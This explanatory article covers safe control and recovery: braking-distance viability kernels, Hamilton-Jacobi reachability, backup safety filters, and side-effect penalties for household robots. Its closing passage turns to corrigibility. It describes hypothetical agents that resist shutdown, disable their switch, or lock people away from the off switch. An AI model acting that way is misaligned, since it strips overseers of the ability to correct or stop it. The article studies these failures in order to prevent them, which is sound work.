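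Researchers are also still working out how to compare such methods. The benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (September 2026) treats reversibility as a scale on which test environments can differ, and aims to measure what its subtitle calls the "Reset-Free RL Cliff". This could be useful because some older tests contained no dead ends. Two of the five simulated robot tasks in *Leave no Trace* were completely reversible, so they could test whether a robot had learned to reset but not whether it had learned to avoid dead ends.

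A slow robot has time to check its moves. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover could stand still for the five or ten seconds it took to compute each plan, but a fast vehicle keeps moving while its computer works.

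## A vehicle that must always be able to stop

A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers ten metres in half a second. If its recovery state is standing still on clear road, the return requirement means it must always be able to stop before it reaches whatever is ahead. Its controller needs a formula or a quick simulation to check this, because position and speed vary continuously and a list of all the states would be infinite.

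A formula is enough for a straight road. A car with speed $v$ and brakes that slow it at a constant rate $b$ travels

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

before it stops. At 20 m/s, with brakes that manage 5 m/s², this is 40 m. If the sensors and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 m first and needs 50 m.

Suppose the car has 60 m of clear road and, for simplicity, brakes that respond at once. It could stop with 20 m to spare. If it instead accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, it travels 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It is then in a dead end, because it needs 48.4 m to stop and has only 39 m of clear road left.

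A check of the car's current state would have allowed this, so the controller has to check the state that its next action would lead to. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable.

### The states from which a vehicle can stay safe

Engineers start with a constraint set $K$, which contains every state that isn't itself a failure. For the car, these are the states in which it hasn't hit anything. The viability kernel is the part of $K$ in which the vehicle can remain safe forever. In the form that *VBOC* (2023) gives for time divided into steps, it is

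$$\{\,x_0\in K:\ \text{some controls } u_0,u_1,u_2,\dots \text{ keep every later state } x_i \text{ in } K\,\}.$$

If $d$ is the length of clear road ahead, the car's viability kernel contains the states with $d\ge v^2/2b$. The state with 39 m of road and a speed of 22 m/s is in $K$ but not in the kernel.

The definition doesn't mention a recovery state. On the straight road this makes no difference, because the car can avoid the obstacle forever if and only if it can stop. But on an empty ring road, a car with no brakes could drive round safely forever and never be able to park. A designer who wants the vehicle to be able to reach a particular place needs the states from which it can get there without leaving $K$. Bansal, Chen and colleagues call these states the reach-avoid set in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017).

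A backward reachable set contains the states from which a system can end up in a given target. For safety, engineers usually choose a target they want to avoid. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The target contains every state in which they are closer than that, and the backward reachable set contains the states from which the first aircraft can't avoid the target if the second flies in the worst possible way. Strictly, the set covers arrivals only at the end of a given period, while a "backward reachable tube" covers arrivals at any time during it. If the period is unlimited, the states outside the tube make up the viability kernel.

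### Computing a margin for every state

Hamilton-Jacobi methods find these sets by giving each state a number. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest failure, with a negative value if the vehicle has already failed. The value of a state is the smallest distance that the vehicle will ever have if it uses the best possible controls:

$$V(x)=\max_{\text{controls}}\ \min_{\text{time}}\ l .$$

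The car's best control is to brake at once, so $V=d-v^2/2b$. With 60 m of road at 20 m/s, $V$ is 20 m. After the second of acceleration, it is $-9.4$ m. The viability kernel consists of the states where $V$ is zero or more.

For most vehicles, nobody can write down a formula for $V$. A computer can instead divide the range of each state variable into steps, which gives a grid of points. It starts with $V=l$ at every point and then repeats

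$$V(x)\;\leftarrow\;\min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u} V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

until the values stop changing. Here $f(x,u)$ is the state that control $u$ leads to after a short time. This is like the backward search on a finite map, except that it works back from failures instead of from a charger. As the time step shrinks, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation that gives the methods their name. To allow for wind or another driver, the computer can also include an opponent who picks the worst disturbance $w$ after seeing the control, which replaces the maximum with $\max_u\min_w V(f(x,u,w))$.

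The difficulty is the number of grid points. With 100 steps per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculated which states are safe for a small car on a race track. They used five variables: two for the car's position and one each for its heading, speed and rate of turn. Their grid had 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. At higher speeds, the safe part of the track was smaller and farther from the edges.

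Wang and colleagues put the practical limit for this method at about six variables. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, which adds rounds of calculation. Some larger models split into parts that a computer can solve separately, and Bansal and colleagues report that this worked for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor drone. The answer is still approximate, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a viability kernel computed on a finite grid may include unsafe states.

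### Checking one way back at a time

It takes less computation to check one return policy than to find every state that has a way back. The policy, called a backup controller, is written in advance, and the method checks whether it would work from the state the vehicle is about to enter. For the car, the policy could be "brake at 5 m/s² until stationary". It comes with a backup set, which is a set of states where the vehicle can stay safely for as long as necessary.

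*Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) lists three conditions for a backup set and its controller. The backup set must lie inside the constraint set, the controller must never command more than the brakes or motors can deliver, and it must keep the vehicle in the backup set once there. A stationary car easily meets the third condition, but some vehicles can't stop. Wang and colleagues' race car had a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s, so its backup controller slowed it almost to that speed and steered it away from the edge of the track. *FastBridge* (2026) uses hovering clear of obstacles as the backup for a fast quadrotor. A hovering drone eventually runs out of charge, so strictly speaking its backup set should be somewhere to land.

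At each step, the controller then does the following.

1. It takes the action that the task controller proposes.
2. It simulates that action for one step, followed by the backup controller.
3. It accepts the action if the simulated run stays in the constraint set and ends in the backup set.
4. Otherwise, it applies the backup controller for one step.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 65 m of clear road ahead. The controller checks once a second, and the task controller always selects the car's current speed. An action passes the check if the road is long enough for the car to travel one more second at that speed and then come to a full stop.

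| Second | Speed | Clear road | Needed to keep speed for a second, then stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m/s | 65 m | 60 m | Keeps its speed |
| 2 | 20 m/s | 45 m | 60 m | Brakes |
| 3 | 15 m/s | 27.5 m | 37.5 m | Brakes |
| 4 | 10 m/s | 15 m | 20 m | Brakes |
| 5 | 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 7.5 m | Keeps its speed |
| 6 | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | Brakes and stops at the obstacle |

The car stops with no distance to spare, so a real designer would add a margin. The simulation should also include any delay before the brakes respond. With a half-second delay, the first row would need 70 m and the car would have to brake immediately. Each row takes only one short simulation. Adding variables to the model makes the simulation longer, but it doesn't multiply the work as it would on a grid.

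### Why the way back persists

The method would be of little use if the vehicle could pass one check and then find, a second later, that it had no safe action left. The property that rules this out is called recursive feasibility, and the proof is short. Suppose the controller accepts action $u_k$ in state $x_k$. It has then simulated a run

$$x_k \xrightarrow{\;u_k\;} x_{k+1} \xrightarrow{\;\pi_b\;} x_{k+2} \xrightarrow{\;\pi_b\;} \cdots \xrightarrow{\;\pi_b\;} x_{k+N}\in S_b ,$$

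where $\pi_b$ is the backup controller, $S_b$ is the backup set and every state is in the constraint set. The vehicle carries out $u_k$ and arrives in $x_{k+1}$. If the next proposed action passes the check, the vehicle again has a simulated run that ends in $S_b$. If it fails, the backup controller moves the vehicle to $x_{k+2}$, and the rest of the old run still leads to $S_b$. Once the vehicle is in $S_b$, the backup controller can keep it there. So if the vehicle has a way back at the start, it has one at every later step.

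Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove a continuous-time version of this, in which a check over a limited period guarantees safety for all future time. The proof requires the vehicle to reach the state $x_{k+1}$ that the simulation predicted. Their model has no disturbances, so the vehicle's motion depends only on the time, its state and its controls.

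If a gust or a patch of gravel can change the outcome, one successful simulation shows only that a return is possible. To guarantee a return, *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) replaces the single backup path with a tube around it that contains the vehicle under any disturbance within set limits. The same proof then works for the tube, but it fails if a disturbance exceeds those limits.

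The vehicle also needs a path that is known to be clear. *FASTER* (2020) presents a planner for drones in unknown surroundings. The planner always keeps a safe path through space the drone has already seen to be empty. In one test, an obstacle was hidden behind a corner. The drone didn't strictly need the safe path at 4 m/s or less, but at 6 m/s or more, a drone without it crashed because it had too little time to replan once the obstacle came into view.

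### Four ways to use a backup

Engineers have built several systems around this idea. They differ mainly in how they obtain a path back to a safe state and in what they do when the task controller proposes an unsafe action.

The Simplex architecture is the oldest of the four compared here. Normally, an advanced controller that is not fully verified drives the vehicle. If a decision module detects that this controller is about to break a safety rule, a simpler backup controller takes over. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers traditionally certify the decision module and the backup controller in advance, so they can use machine learning in the advanced one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed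 manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a predictive safety filter for controllers that are still learning. At each step, the filter looks for a plan that would keep the vehicle safe after the proposed action, and changes the action if necessary. Because it isn't limited to a fixed manoeuvre, it can find a way back to safety that a fixed backup controller would miss, such as swerving and then braking. But it has to solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving. Agrawal and Panagou point out that such problems can take a lot of computing and that the solver can fail without warning.

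A control barrier function is a safety margin $h(x)$ that a filter prevents from shrinking too fast. In a simple version, the filter requires

$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\alpha h ,$$

so the margin has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. For the car, the margin could be the road that would be left after an emergency stop, $h=d-v^2/2b$. With $\alpha$ equal to 1 per second, the condition limits the acceleration $a$ to

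$$a\ \le\ b\left(\frac{h}{v}-1\right).$$

At 20 m/s, the car may keep its speed with a margin of 20 m, but must brake at 2.5 m/s² with a margin of 10 m and at the full 5 m/s² with no margin. The ride is smoother than if the car drove normally until the last moment and then braked hard.

For a more complicated vehicle, a margin that accounts for motor and brake limits is hard to find. Wang and colleagues found that one standard formula, which omits those limits, counted many unsafe states on the race track as safe. A backup control barrier function avoids the problem by simulating the backup controller and using the smallest margin along that run as $h$. The filter then applies the permitted command closest to the task controller's command.

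Gatekeeper also simulates the backup controller, but it tests several switching times to find how long the vehicle can continue its task first. It accepts the latest time that ends safely. If none does, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. Model predictive shielding, a related method, tests only a switch after the next step, as in the table above.

### Changing lanes for no reason

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods that simulate a backup controller. One test used a simulated car with eight state variables, including tyre forces, on a straight 300 m road with five lanes. The task controller followed its lane at 10 m/s. The backup controller moved the car to an empty lane, crossing a lane where another vehicle was driving. The filters checked every 0.05 seconds and simulated three seconds of the backup. Gatekeeper could also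 let the task controller continue for up to six seconds before switching to the backup.

In a second test, a robot had to travel down a hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup controller drove it into a recess in the wall, where it could avoid the obstacle. The results are averages over five trials of each test.

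| Method | Task controller in charge, road | Task controller in charge, hallway | Reached the goal in the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | 55.3% | no |
| Gatekeeper | 100% | 87.5% | yes |

On the road, the first two filters made the car change lanes even though its own lane was clear, to preserve its ability to make a backup lane change it didn't need. In the hallway, they sent the robot back to the recess each time the obstacle approached, so the robot never reached the goal. Gatekeeper let the obstacle pass once and then calculated that the robot could reach the goal, where it would also be safe, before the obstacle returned.

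These were a few simulated trials in situations that suited gatekeeper, but they show how much success at the task can depend on when the filter assumes the vehicle will switch. Gatekeeper may allow the car into a state where the backup lane change would cause a crash if it began immediately but would be safe four seconds later. This is fine if the car can be relied on to carry out the rest of the accepted plan. If a passenger must be able to trigger the backup at any moment, the designer needs the more cautious check. Gatekeeper also has to predict the other vehicle's movements for up to nine seconds on this road, instead of about three.

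### When the backup controller is too timid

All these filters except the predictive one depend on the designer's choice of backup controller. If the car's backup controller brakes at only 2.5 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort, the filter requires 80 m of clear road at 20 m/s instead of 40 m. On a winding road with only 40 m visible ahead, the filter would limit the car to about 14 m/s. The brakes could stop the car from 20 m/s in that distance, but the filter's limit is based only on the braking that the backup controller would use.

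A simulation that is too short can have the same effect. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s. If the filter simulates only three seconds of braking, the run doesn't end in the backup set, so the filter would limit the car to 15 m/s even on an empty road. A longer simulation fixes this but takes more computing. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) proposes a filter that enlarges its safe set during flight instead, and compares it with longer simulations on a simulated quadrotor descending through a narrow slot.

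The choice of backup manoeuvre also matters. A car at 20 m/s with 35 m of clear road can't stop in time, but may still be able to change lanes. A filter whose only backup is braking would have slowed the car well before that point. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, found that with a good backup policy, the safe set comes close to the largest possible one in many practical problems. A designer who can think of a good manoeuvre can therefore use less computation to get much of what the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation would provide.

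### When the prediction is wrong

A model that overestimates braking is more dangerous than an overly cautious backup. Suppose the simulation assumes braking at 5 m/s², but the road is damp and the car manages only 4 m/s². When the car is 60 m from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, the filter lets it keep its speed for another second because it calculates that the car can still stop in the remaining 40 m. The car actually needs 50 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s despite full braking.

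If the designer had assumed 4 m/s² from the start, the filter would have required 70 m before letting the car keep its speed. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) refines this approach. It tightens the safety conditions along the simulated run by a bound on the prediction error. The bound has to be right, and a generous one slows the vehicle when the road is dry.

A wet patch can also change how the car should brake. Gacsi and colleagues studied roads where one side has less grip. If every wheel brakes as hard as it can, the grippier side pulls harder and the car may spin. Braking both sides equally keeps the car straight, but it takes longer to stop. Their controller allows a limited amount of spin so that the car can stop sooner, though they tested it only in simulation. They also mention a smaller gap in the usual guarantee. Software checks the simulated run only at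 separate moments, so the vehicle could break a limit between two checks.

Leaving a disturbance out of the model can cause a crash on real hardware. *LBA-CBF* (2026) reports tests in which a quadrotor had to hover near an obstacle while a fan blew on it. The filter used a control barrier function without a backup controller, but it relied on a model of the drone's motion in the same way. When the model ignored the wind, the drone hovered for about eight seconds and then crashed into the obstacle. The paper's proposed filter estimates the wind during flight by comparing 250,000 possible wind forces with the drone's recent movements. It kept the drone safe in another test, with a weight swinging from a rope.

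Some filters are designed to recover after a prediction has failed. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warned that even minor deviations from the model can leave a predictive safety filter with no plan that meets its conditions. They added a second calculation that always has a solution, because it allows the vehicle to break the limits with a penalty, and showed that it steers the vehicle back towards states where the original filter works. For the car on the damp road, this would mean braking as hard as possible from the moment the error appears. That may reduce the damage, but the car would still have ten metres too little road to stop in.

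The car's designer knows what the car must be able to do, but a household robot can break or use up things that nobody thought to include in a recovery state.

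## A household robot that should not close off any state

A household robot that can always get back to its charger may still break a vase, because breaking the vase doesn't affect its route back. The designer could add "vase unbroken" to the recovery state, but a house has thousands of other things the robot might ruin. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls such damage a side effect, meaning a disruption of the agent's surroundings that its objective doesn't require.

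One shortcut is to make the starting arrangement of the whole house the recovery state. This protects the vase, but it also forbids useful work such as making an omelette, because the robot can't put broken eggs back together. If the designer lets it break eggs anyway, the starting state becomes unreachable, and the requirement gives the robot no further reason to spare the vase.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure that covers every state. The robot may close off states, but it loses reward in proportion to how many it closes off.

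### Counting what an action closes off

At each step, the robot receives its task reward $r$ minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the penalty matters. The baseline state $s'$ is the state that the world would be in under some default, such as the robot doing nothing. The measure $d$ is called relative reachability:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

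$R(s;x)$ is the robot's access to state $x$ from state $s$. In the simplest version, it is the probability of ever reaching $x$ under the best possible policy, so if nothing is random, it is 1 when $x$ is reachable and 0 when it isn't. The formula averages the access the robot has lost, compared with the baseline, over all $|S|$ states.

Suppose a robot is on the left side of a room and needs to get to the right side, but a vase is in the way. It can drive straight through the vase or take a longer route around it. The room has four states, all reachable if the robot stays where it is.

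| State | Access if the robot stays put | Access after it breaks the vase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot left, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot right, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot left, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot right, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot has lost two states out of four, so $d=0.5$. If it goes round, it can still reach all four, and $d=0$.

The measure depends on which states the robot loses as well as how many it has left. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, whose four states record which vases are broken. Suppose the red vase would have broken by default, but instead it is whole and the robot has broken the blue one. Two of the four states are reachable either way. The penalty is still 0.25, because the robot can no longer reach the state in which only the red vase is broken. Being able to reach a different state doesn't reduce the penalty,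 since the formula counts only losses.

A broken vase may be repairable. To allow for this, a second version of the measure sets $R(s;x)$ to $\gamma_r^{\,n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps from $s$ to $x$ and $\gamma_r$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma_r=0.99$ and a repair that takes 50 steps, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.2 instead of 0.5. This discounted version also slightly penalizes ordinary movements that take the robot farther from some states.

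### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but houses change even when a robot does nothing. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna gave the example of a person eating a sandwich. Once the sandwich is gone, the robot can no longer reach any state that contains it, and receives the same penalty as if it had destroyed the sandwich itself. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sandwich away from the person. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

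The inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sandwich anyway, so the robot is not penalized for it. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the robot undoes its own good work. Suppose its task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. In the baseline the vase is broken, so a robot that has saved it may be penalized at every step for the difference. It can collect the reward for the rescue, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

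A third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing instead of its last action. The robot incurs the penalty for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, so it has nothing to gain by reversing the rescue.

Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed damage. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole after that step, and by the time it lands, a broken vase is what would have happened anyway. The stepwise version therefore simulates a period of doing nothing from both states and replaces $R(s;x)$ with

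$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R(s_k;x),$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ further steps of doing nothing. The dropped vase breaks in one simulation but not in the other, so the robot pays when it lets go.

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a case that this doesn't fix. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the robot for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the robot is outside, the default outcome already includes the broken vase, so the robot has no reason to go back and close the door. They recommended the inaction baseline instead, which gives the robot a reason to close it.

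That brings back offsetting, where the robot undoes the effects of its own actions. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that offsetting is good when it reverses a step towards the task, like opening the door, and bad when it reverses the purpose of the task, like saving the vase. None of the baselines distinguishes these two cases. The 2020 paper suggests rewarding the robot for every state in which the task is complete, so that it would lose reward by undoing its work. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to prevent this might also outweigh the penalty for real damage, and that many tasks have no clear point of completion.

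"Doing nothing" may not be a sensible default either. Krakovna and colleagues mention a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. A stepwise penalty therefore wouldn't discourage the car from spilling a passenger's coffee. Starting the comparison before the trip would help, because a car that does nothing from then on stays in the garage. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a system may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. For vehicles, the designer might use a backup controller as the default, though someone has to write one for each type of situation.

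### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in 2018 in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the robot heads for a goal. In another, the robot has to rescue a vase from a belt. In the third, a box blocks the robot's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the robot can still move it.

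They compared relative reachability with unreachability, a simpler penalty that depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. When the baseline is the starting state, unreachability is a soft version of the return requirement.

| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Usually left it alone | Saved it | Pushed it into the corner |
| Unreachability, starting state | Left it alone | Saved it | Pushed it into the corner |
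| Relative reachability, starting state | Took it off the belt | Saved it | Kept it movable |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Left it alone | Put it back, in three of four versions | Kept it movable |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Left it alone | Saved it | Kept it movable |

Unreachability failed in the box world because the robot ends up on the far side of the box whichever way it pushes, so it can never restore the starting arrangement. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the robot takes the shorter one. Relative reachability gives a higher penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because that closes off more states.

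The result with the sushi also makes unreachability look better than it is. The starting state was out of reach whatever the robot did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and couldn't influence the robot. Krakovna said on AXRP that this was an artefact of the gridworld.

The only inaction version that passed the vase test used no discounting and counted only losses of reachable states. A robot that has taken the vase off the belt can still put it back, so it hasn't lost access to any states and has no penalty to avoid by doing so.

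These results are about the best each penalty could do, because for every combination the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted. That measure includes the side effects, and the designer of a real robot would have to choose $\beta$ without it.

### Keeping goals attainable instead of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, kept the idea but replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of extra reward functions that it never has to pursue. It only has to avoid changing how well it could pursue them. For an action $a$ in state $s$, its reward becomes

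$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest total reward the robot could collect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The weight $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$.

Turner and colleagues drew the extra goals at random, and as few as five were enough. They argue that this works because the same events help or hinder many goals. Breaking a factory machine, for instance, makes it harder to produce anything that machine makes, so even random goals can discourage the robot from breaking it.

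Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, including the ones with the box and the vase on the belt, and the full version passed all five. A version that used the starting state as its baseline interfered by stopping a pallet on its way to a person, and one that used the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability failed two of the tests, but the version tested used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used the same design choices as their method. The results are therefore stronger evidence for those choices than for using goals instead of states. Using goals is more practical, though, because relative reachability requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other, while this method normally used 30 goals.

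The absolute-value bars in the formula mean that gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this mainly to stop the robot from resisting shutdown, but it can also penalise the robot for preventing damage. If the vase in the four-state room is falling and the robot catches it, all four states stay reachable, whereas only two would have been if it had done nothing. Relative reachability gives no penalty for this. If it counted gains too, the penalty would be 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains can impede desirable changes.

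The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues turns the penalty into a reward for being ready for the next job. It imagines that, after the current task, someone gives the robot a new one, which is to reach a state $i$ chosen at random. If the robot needs $n$ steps to get there and would have needed $n'$ from the baseline state, its credit in a world without chance is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} .$$

If the person eats the sandwich by default, $n'$ is infinite for any task that involves the sandwich. The credit is then zero whatever the robot does, so the robot gains nothing by taking the sandwich away. Subtracting the credit from $\gamma^{n'}$ gives the loss that discounted relative reachability counts, so the two methods create the same incentives in such a world.

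This paper also defines an incentive to interfere. The robot has one if, when it receives only the credit for future tasks and no task reward, some policy does better than the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds, and left the general case open.

Later tests included a harder world, in which the robot collects coins and can trap boxes on the way. The table gives the average number of side effects per run, or of interferences in the sushi world.

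| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned estimate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The robot that was rewarded for being able to return lost that reward when it collected its first coin, because collecting a coin is irreversible. After that, it pushed boxes wherever was quickest. The exact method caused no side effects but didn't work with three boxes. A small neural network did, but it still trapped about one box per run.

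Choosing future tasks at random treats every task as equally likely. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) instead describes a planner that estimates the expected effort of tasks the robot may face later. In one example, the robot has to move a block out of the way. An ordinary planner puts it in the blue region, where the next task needs space, and then has to move it again. The anticipatory planner puts it elsewhere from the start, which takes slightly more effort at first. This method protects the tasks that the designer expects more than it protects others.

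### A price instead of a ban

A penalty lets the robot close off states when the reward is large enough. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for driving straight across the room, which breaks the vase, and 9 for going round it. Breaking the vase incurs a penalty of $0.5\beta$, so the robot goes round if $\beta$ is above 2. Suppose also that an omelette is worth 50 points and that breaking the eggs closes off half the states, which again incurs a penalty of $0.5\beta$. The robot makes the omelette if $\beta$ is below 100. Any weight between 2 and 100 gives the right behaviour in both cases, whereas a strict ban would rule out the omelette.

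The 2020 paper sets the weight without knowing what the damage might be, by using the highest value at which the robot still completes its task. For the 50-point omelette, this would be just under 100, which easily protects the vase. But if the omelette were worth only 1 point, the designer would have to lower the weight below 2, and the robot would then drive through the vase. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar method, lowering $\lambda$ until the robot starts to work. In their gridworlds, the robot never finished if $\lambda$ was above 1, because reaching the goal ended the run and reduced the value of every extra goal to zero, so the robot received $1-\lambda$ for reaching it.

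The penalty for each new breakage also shrinks as damage builds up. Breaking the eggs and breaking the vase each halve the number of states that the robot can reach. If it has already broken the eggs, breaking the vase closes off half of the remaining states, which is a quarter of the total. The penalty for the vase is then $0.25\beta$, and the robot drives through it unless $\beta$ is above 4. The penalty for the tenth breakage of this kind is less than a thousandth of $\beta$. Since $d$ can never exceed 1, the penalty for burning the house down would be at most twice the penalty for breaking the first vase. Relative reachability is more sensitive to the amount of damage than unreachability, which is at its maximum after any irreversible step, but it gives almost the same penalty for ten broken vases as for a hundred.

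A designer can combine the two approaches by forbidding the few losses that no task could justify, such as losing the way back to the charger, and penalizing the rest.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer another way to set the weight, which is to adjust it while the agent works. They replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. After each action, they update the weight by

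$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average that the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha=0.05$, one full violation raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless actions lower it. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target. The method has to see harm before it can respond, so it suits frequent, minor harms better than a single irreversible one.

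### Which states count?

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, although people care about some states more than others. Krakovna told AXRP about the researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the owner might have needed that particular water, and the spill itself doesn't show which is the case. She agreed that a useful measure probably can't avoid human preferences, and suggested including them by weighting the states or by choosing which details a state includes.

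A designer who has to learn people's preferences anyway might still have a reason to add a separate penalty. Krakovna wasn't certain, but thought the penalty might make the robot's reward easier to interpret, because one identifiable part of the reward would be about avoiding side effects.

The penalty for the same robot breaking the same vase depends on how the states are described, even if nobody intends the description to express a preference. In the four-state room, the penalty is 0.5. If the description also records which of ten places the whole vase is in, there are 22 states and breaking the vase closes off 20 of them, so the penalty rises to 0.91. If the description leaves out the vase's position but distinguishes 1,000 arrangements of the broken pieces, all of which the robot can produce, the penalty falls to about 0.001.

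Very detailed descriptions cause a further problem, because any movement changes the exact position of every draught and speck of dust. Lindner and colleagues argue that the robot will then either do nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for it to move, cause real damage that is penalized no differently from moving dust. Coarser descriptions help, though small disturbances can still grow into large ones, as they do in the weather. Krakovna and colleagues propose partial credit for reaching a state similar to the original, but the designer then has to define "similar", which is again a decision about what matters.

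The number of states is also an obstacle, because a house with a million states has about a trillion pairs of states to compare. A robot could instead use a sample of states, a set of goals or a learned estimate. But a learned estimate can miss damage that an exact calculation would catch, as the trapped boxes in the 2020 experiments show.

Newer household tests cover related failures but not these penalties. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that work with connected devices in a home, agents generally intervened wrongly more often than they failed to intervene, though one model, Gemma, often failed to act when it should have. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test with 161 household scenarios in which prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but worse at completing tasks.

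Relative reachability also counts only the states that the robot itself could bring about. If it locks the family out of the kitchen and keeps the key, it has closed off nothing by this measure, because it can still let them in. The family would probably count this as a loss, since they can no longer get in without the robot's help. The loss is worse if the robot's off switch is in the kitchen, because they can't reach it.

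## An off switch that people must be able to use

If "off" is the recovery state, people must be able to start the return to it, and the agent must let them. The return requirement doesn't ensure this, because it only requires that the agent itself be able to get back. A household robot that has locked itself in the kitchen with its off switch meets the requirement, since it could press the switch at any moment, even though the family outside can't reach it. For a robot that only has to get back to its charger, it's enough that the robot can make the trip.

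In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. A corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents. This last condition is a return requirement in which people, not the agent, must be able to bring about the recovery state.

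### Why an agent might disable its switch

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses whichever action gives it the highest average score. It doesn't have to fear being turned off to resist it, because it usually can't finish its task once it is off.

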